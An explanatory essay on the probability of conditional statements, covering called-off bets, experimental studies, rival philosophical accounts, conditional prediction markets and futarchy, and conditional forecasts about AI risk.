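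On this analysis, "if B, then if C, then A" means the same as "if B and C, then A". To block Lewis's argument, Gilio and Sanfilippo have to deny that the two forms are always equivalent. This is a real drawback, since Égré and colleagues cite an experiment in which people seem to treat them as the same.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) applies Cooper's "if" to language models. It starts from a model's probabilities for nine combinations, since the condition and the statement can each be true, false or neither. It then divides the total probability of the combinations that make the conditional true by the total probability of those that make it either true or false. When the second total is practically zero, the method drops that pair of condition and statement. Égré and colleagues instead assign a probability of 1, by convention, to a conditional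 that is certain to be void, so a probability of 1 in their system need not express any confidence in the statement.

### What people say when the condition fails

Politzer and colleagues tested whether people treat "if" sentences and conditional bets alike. They recruited 178 French speakers in a public library and split them at random into six groups. Everyone saw a picture of seven chips, four square and three round. Three of the square chips and two of the round ones were black. Two groups read the sentence "if the chip is square then it is black", about a chip drawn at random. The other four read that Mary had bet Peter one euro on this sentence.

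The participants first gave the chances that the sentence was true or false, or that Mary would win or lose.

| Answer for "true" or "wins" | Sentence | Bet |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4, the probability of black given square | 69% | 61% |
| 3/7, the probability of square and black | 14% | 17% |
| 6/7, the probability of the material conditional | 2% | 2% |
| Other | 15% | 20% |

The two columns are close, and almost nobody used the material conditional. Most people left out the round chips, although Mary's chance of collecting money was only 3/7.

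Some groups then had to suppose that the chip was round. When the options included a third answer, 52% of the sentence group said that the sentence was neither true nor false, and 28% called it false. In the bet group, 79% said that the bet was off, and 10% said that Mary lost. When the form offered only two answers, 13% of the sentence group and 27% of the bet group wrote in the third. One participant explained that the bet was only about square chips, so "here there is no bet".

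The groups averaged about thirty people, so the gap between 52% and 79% is roughly eight participants, though it was statistically significant. A repeat with 234 psychology students showed the same trends. Only about half gave the conditional probability for the sentence, but they did as well as the library sample on the bet. Both results suggest that people find it easier to ignore cases where the condition fails when they think about a bet.

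One group was asked for Mary's chance of winning if the chip was black. A black square chip wins, so anyone who ignored round chips here too would have answered 100%, but nobody did. The most common answer, given by 55%, was 3/5, the share of black chips that are square. That is her chance of winning if a refund counts as not winning. Politzer and colleagues thought the question had confused people, so the result is weak evidence about conditionals inside other conditionals.

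Participants in the study estimated chances but were never asked to price a bet. In an earlier experiment, Oberauer and Wilhelm asked people how much they would bet on a conditional. The amounts correlated only weakly with the stated probabilities, at about 0.15. The betting test may therefore be better for thinking about an "if" sentence than for eliciting a probability from someone who dislikes gambling.

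In a later study of de Finetti's table, Baratgin, Over and Politzer also included conditions whose truth was uncertain. They found more support for his table than for its rivals, including Cooper's. Égré and colleagues reply that judgments about single sentences leave out how people reason from one sentence to another.

### Rival accounts

Adams and Edgington accept the price but not the truth table. On their view a conditional has no truth value of its own, and P(A|B) measures how acceptable it is. Lewis's argument then doesn't apply, because there is no proposition whose probability he could calculate. The difficulty is explaining compounds of conditionals, and why people say that "if it rains, the match will be cancelled" was true once it has rained and the match is off. Even Adams admitted that it is tempting to say so. The dispute makes no practical difference to a single called-off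 bet, because both sides give it the same price and the same three results.

Robert Stalnaker treated conditionals as ordinary propositions. In his theory, "if B, then A" is true if A is true in the closest possible world where B is true, meaning the one most like ours. The sentence therefore has a truth value even when B is false. This suits remarks like "if you touch that wire, you'll get a shock", which seem right even if nobody touches it. The theory also handles nested conditionals, and research on it continues, for example in *Conditionals Based on Selection Functions, Modal Operators and Probabilities* (2025).

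But its probabilities depend on which worlds are closest. Suppose the closest even roll to 1 is 2, to 3 is 4, and to 5 is 6. "If it lands even, it is a six" is then true on a 5 or a 6, so its probability is 1/3, as Adams' thesis requires. If you then learn that the die did not land on six, the sentence is still true on a 5 and has probability 1/5, but the probability of a six given an even number drops to 0. Lewis proved that no choice of closest worlds avoids this kind of mismatch in general. A bet on Stalnaker's conditional would also be hard to settle after an odd roll, since nobody can observe the closest world.

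*In Defence of the Material Conditional* (2026) argues that the material conditional captures the meaning of lawlike sentences, which we can paraphrase as "A whenever B", and that its apparent absurdities come from misreading them. This is plausible for general laws. Rolling a two refutes "Whenever this die lands even, it is a six", and rolling an odd number does not. But for a forecast about a single roll, such as "If this roll is even, it will be a six", the material conditional gives a probability of 2/3, which is far too high.

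The British philosopher Michael Dummett questioned the comparison with betting in his 1959 essay "Truth". He pointed out that a bet has agreed consequences for winning and for losing, so a refund is a third result. An assertion has no such pair of consequences. Its point is to rule something out, and the speaker is wrong if that thing happens. Dummett saw no further difference, if it doesn't happen, between having said something true and having asserted nothing.

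His objection has some force after the event, and it fits the finding that people were more willing to call the bet off than to call the sentence neither true nor false. But before the event, the distinction affects how confident a speaker should be. Someone who says "if it lands even, it is a six" has a 2/3 chance of not being wrong, but only because half of all rolls are odd. If the die lands even, the speaker is wrong two times out of three.

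## Writing and reading conditional forecasts and markets

Forecasting websites and prediction markets use called-off bets to estimate how likely one event is if another happens first. Metaculus, a site where people submit probabilities and earn scores for accuracy, calls its version a conditional pair. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) gives an example in which forecasters estimated the chance that the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would fall below $1 trillion. They put it at 56% if the rival search engine Bing reached a 5% market share and 44% if it didn't.

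Once Bing's share is known, Metaculus annuls the forecast whose condition failed and scores the other one. Nobody stakes money, so the annulled forecast goes unscored instead of being refunded. Metaculus has a separate result, "ambiguous", for questions whose answer nobody can establish.

A forecaster's two conditional probabilities must be consistent with their other probabilities. Someone who gives Bing a 10% chance and accepts the conditional forecasts of 56% and 44% must give Alphabet's fall a probability of 0.10 × 56% + 0.90 × 44% = 45.2%. Whatever Bing's chances, this probability must lie between 44% and 56%. The check is reliable for one person's forecasts but not for a crowd's, because the site publishes medians, and the medians of several coherent sets of forecasts can be incoherent.

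### Money locked up by unlikely conditions

A conditional market works the same way with money, and the operator reverses the trades if B does not happen. These refunds weaken the incentive to correct a wrong price.

Suppose B has a probability of 2% and the called-off bet on A trades at 0.60. A trader who values it at 0.75 expects to gain 0.15 per ticket if B happens, so the overall expected gain is 0.02 × 0.15 = 0.003 per ticket. The market holds the trader's 0.60 until the bet is settled or called off. At 4% interest, that money would earn 0.024 in a year, eight times the expected gain, so the trade is worthwhile only if the wait is shorter than about six weeks.

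Conditions cause less trouble when they are more likely. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, from the newsletter of the prediction market site Manifold, describes a hypothetical market on whether there will be a war by 2030 if a particular candidate wins an election. The candidate has an even chance of winning, and the market trades at 50% when a trader believes 80%. The trader's expected gain is 0.15 on an outlay of 0.50, or 30%. That is more than the roughly 22% that savings at 4% a year would return in five years, though the newsletter concludes that the trade isn't worth making at that savings rate.

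The alternative to a refund is to trade "A and B" and "B" as separate tickets. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Conditional Markets*, a set of slides from 2002, splits a dollar into tickets on whether the United States moves troops and whether there is a war. People can then swap "troops" tickets for "war and troops" tickets, and the exchange rate is the probability of war given that the troops move. The trader in the example above could proceed as follows:

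1. Pay 0.60 for 0.60 of a ticket on B and 0.60 of a ticket on "not B".
2. Swap the tickets on B for one full ticket on "A and B".
3. Sell the tickets on "not B" for 0.60 × 0.98 = 0.588.

After step 2 the trader holds a called-off bet, with the "not B" tickets supplying the refund. In step 3 the trader sells the refund. This leaves only 0.012 at risk, and the trader still expects to gain 0.003, so the expected return rises from 0.5% to 25%. But the trader now loses the 0.012 if B fails, so the trade also depends on the probability of B.

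*Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025) recommends replacing refunds with linked tickets like these. They have two drawbacks. Whoever takes the other side still has to lock up money, and will want a better price unless the operator pays interest. The conditional probability is also a ratio of two small prices, here 0.012 and 0.02. If the market quotes only whole cents, the first price rounds to 0.01 and the ratio drops from 0.60 to 0.50.

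### A law that helps but looks harmful

Even a perfectly accurate conditional price is easy to misread. Suppose a country is considering a licensing law for AI developers, and traders want to know whether a serious AI incident will follow. Both the law and an incident are more likely if AI progress is fast. The law would cut the risk of an incident by a quarter whether progress is fast or slow.

| AI progress | Probability | Chance that the law passes | Risk without the law | Risk with the law |
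|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 50% | 80% | 40% | 30% |
| Slow | 50% | 20% | 10% | 7.5% |

If the law passes, the probability that progress is fast rises to 80%. The fair price of a bet on an incident, called off if the law fails, is therefore 0.80 × 30% + 0.20 × 7.5% = 25.5%. If the law fails, the probability of fast progress is 20%, so the fair price of a bet on an incident, called off if the law passes, is 0.20 × 40% + 0.80 × 10% = 16%.

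The prices of 25.5% and 16% correctly measure the risk of an incident on learning that the law has passed or failed, respectively, but a legislator needs to know how passing the law would change that risk. If a coin toss decided whether it passed, the risk would be 18.75% with the law and 25% without it, so a legislator who concluded from the prices that the law causes incidents would be wrong.

One remedy is to put the common cause into the condition. Bets that stand only if progress is fast would trade at 30% with the law and 40% without it. But the question writer has to think of the common cause in advance and define "fast progress" well enough for someone to settle the bet. The conditions are also less likely to be met, and fast progress without the law has a probability of only 10%.

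This matters for advice like that in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which urges forecasters to help decision-makers by asking how AI timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic scenarios. An ordinary conditional forecast doesn't answer that question, but forecasters can estimate the effect itself. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) found that language models, given the researchers' plans, could do this with small errors for a wide range of economic experiments. Those forecasts can be checked against experimental results, but a forecast of a national licensing law's effect normally can't.

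### The dispute over decision markets

A decision market runs one conditional market for each option and uses the prices to choose an option. Hanson recalls in *My Best Idea* (2026) that he first posted the idea in April 1996. He calls its use in government "futarchy".

Some online organisations that issue their own crypto tokens now make decisions this way. In a typical design, described in Robin Markets' *Decision markets*, traders buy and sell an organisation's token in a "pass" market and a "fail" market. The organisation takes the decision whose market has the higher token price, and the operator reverses every trade in the other market. Traders can't withdraw their assets until the decision is made, according to Robin Markets' *How to trade decision markets*. MetaDAO, a larger operator, counts 96 proposals from 14 organisations since November 2023, according to Solana Compass' *MetaDAO*,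 which cites MetaDAO's documentation.

In 2022, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued in *Prediction market does not imply causation* that conditional markets have the same problems as observational studies. Dynomight later proposed a test with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads or always lands tails, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher market price and refund all bets on the other. A day before trading ends, the organiser reveals which way coin B always lands.

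Manifold user Bolton Bailey ran this as a live market. Coin A was the better choice given what traders knew at the start, but they pushed coin B up to about 90%. They had good reason to, because if coin B turned out to be all tails, its price would collapse, the market would flip coin A, and coin B's buyers would get a refund. The price was a reasonable estimate of the chance of heads given that the market flips coin B, but a poor guide to which coin to flip.

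Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that such prices are biased. He says the bias arises because traders set prices before new information arrives, and someone decides only after it does. In Bailey's market, the prices were sound again by the time it closed.

That reassurance does not hold in Dynomight's second design. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30, closes the market on a 1, and reveals coin B on a 2. Closing and revealing are equally likely to come first. If coin B is in the lead, it gets flipped if the market closes suddenly or if coin B is revealed to be all heads. The total probability of this is 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.59 = 0.795. The fair price of coin B is then 0.59/0.795, or about 0.74, which is higher than coin A's, so a sudden close would select the wrong coin. The mistake matters little here, but by the same calculation any trick coin with more than a 43% chance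 of being all heads would be priced above coin A.

Hanson proposes holding a new market just before each possible closing time, with "wait" as a third option. He also recommends announcing decisions shortly before making them and letting people with inside information trade. These measures would work in the licensing example if traders already knew whether progress was fast. The prices would then be 30% and 40%, or 7.5% and 10%, and the law would look helpful in both cases. The measures would not help if lawmakers voted months later in response to news that traders had not yet seen.

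#### Deciding at random

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests sometimes leaving the decision to chance, because a random decision is no evidence about the circumstances. But a little randomness barely changes the ordinary prices. If the decision on the licensing law were left to a coin toss 5% of the time, the prices would move from 25.5% and 16% to about 25.2% and 16.5%. The law would look harmful until about 60% of the decisions were made by coin toss.

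Bets that stand only when the coin flip determines the choice would have the right prices, 18.75% and 25%. But each would have only a 2.5% chance of standing, so they would lock up traders' money for very little expected gain.

Hanson's less disruptive version is to reject at random 5% of the proposals that would otherwise pass. If a bet on an incident stands only after such a rejection, it would trade at 0.80 × 40% + 0.20 × 10% = 34%. Comparing this with 25.5% correctly shows that the law cuts the risk by a quarter in the circumstances where it tends to pass. Again, the bet would stand only 2.5% of the time.

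Critics object that if decisions are random, market prices no longer determine them. Most decisions must be random to correct the ordinary prices. If the bets stand only when the decision is random, officials can still consult the prices the rest of the time. But a company that would profit from the law could then push the prices in its favour, knowing that it would usually get its money back. The objection seems right about a government that follows market prices automatically, but it is weaker against a committee that treats them as one piece of evidence.

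Manipulation is also a concern without randomness. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways someone could raise a proposal's "pass" price even if the proposal adds no comparable value, and concludes that human reviewers must screen proposals.

### Conditional forecasts about AI

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI. At the end of the project, the median forecast of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% in the sceptical group, which consisted mainly of "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. By their own conditional forecasts, the answer to one of the best questions would narrow a 22.7-point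 gap by only about 1.2 points. Most of the disagreement was therefore about what would follow from events in the 2020s rather than about the events themselves.

The institute also searched more systematically for informative questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and turned their answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event, and the probability of human extinction from AI if the event happened and if it did not. The researchers scored each question by how much learning its answer would change the extinction forecast on average, so even a dramatic event scored low if it was very unlikely.

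Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The comparison relies on eight people's predictions of how they would change their minds, and many people are bad at predicting that.

Later work on biological risk gives some idea of whether forecasts change as predicted. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters about the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

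A single forecaster can coherently give both numbers only if they assign the condition a probability of 20% or less, since 0.20 × 1.5% is already 0.3%. Most participants did expect the condition to be met only after 2030, but the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had reached the required level by April 2025.

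On those answers, the forecast should have risen to about 1.5%, unless the experts had learned something else that lowered it. Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 77 forecasters about a slightly broader event in the same year, and the median was still 0.3% (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The 1.5% was therefore a poor guide to what a similar group would think once the condition held. Because the panel was different, this doesn't show that anyone failed to update.

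Parry and colleagues also compared the same people's forecasts before and after they learned the results of a randomized trial, which tested whether AI helped 153 novices with laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. The median forecast was that 27% of those with AI would complete the three core tasks, against 12% of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The median was 0.7% on the condition that a later trial found a success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without.

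The Forecasting Research Institute now asks many questions in this form. In its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert predicts 500,000 deaths a year from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. As with the licensing law, AI may not cause all of the difference, because a world with rapid AI progress may also be richer or more stable. In the institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists give an exceptionally rapid scenario a 14% probability, so by their estimate there is an 86% chance that nobody will ever be able to check the forecasts conditional on it.

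### Checking AI forecasters for consistency

The ratio formula lets a tester check forecasts for consistency before the outcomes are known, which is useful now that AI systems produce forecasts in large numbers. The tester asks a model for P(B), P(A|B) and P(A and B) in separate sessions, so that it can't adjust one answer to fit another. Suppose the answers are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20. The first two imply that P(A and B) is 0.15, so an opponent who could bet at the model's prices would be sure to gain 0.05.

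A consistency test can also catch the misreading in the licensing example. A model asked for the probability of an incident "if the law passes" might report the effect of passing it, 18.75%. Since the law has a 50% chance of passing, that answer implies a probability of about 9.4% that the law passes and an incident happens. The model should give 12.75% when asked for that probability directly. The mismatch would show that the model had answered a different question, even if its estimate of the law's effect was correct.

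Coherent answers can still be inaccurate, and a model that always answered 0.50, 0.50 and 0.25 would pass every time.

### Bets that nobody can collect

All of these methods assume that a unit of money, or a point on a scoreboard, is worth the same whether or not A happens. This assumption fails for catastrophes. Suppose the parties settle a called-off bet only after the result is known, and money is worth u times as much to the buyer if A happens as it is if A doesn't. Let p be the buyer's P(A|B) and q the price. Given B, the buyer gains 1 − q, worth u(1 − q), with probability p, and loses q with probability 1 − p. The bet is fair when

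up(1 − q) = (1 − p)q, so q = up/(up + 1 − p).

If money is worth the same whether or not A happens, u is 1 and the price equals p. With p at 0.10, the price is 0.18 if money is worth twice as much after A, as it might be after a flood that destroys the buyer's house, and 0.053 if it is worth half as much. If A is human extinction, nobody can collect, so u and the price are both zero. A buyer would pay nothing for the ticket whether they thought the probability of extinction was 1% or 90%.

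Scores have the same defect. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites forecasts of whether AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100, given each of four earlier events. If humanity were reduced that far, probably no one would be scoring forecasts, so a forecaster who answers 0% gets the best possible score in every future where scoring is likely. Forecasters may still answer sincerely, but the scoring gives them no incentive to do so.

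Paying the worried person in advance avoids part of the problem. A sceptic hands over $100 now, and the worried person repays it with interest in 25 years if humanity survives. At 4% interest, an ordinary loan would require a repayment of about $267. If the chance of extinction is 10%, the fair repayment is $267/0.90, or about $296. An interest rate of 4.4% with no chance of extinction would give the same figure, so a small disagreement about interest rates could hide a large one about the chance of extinction.
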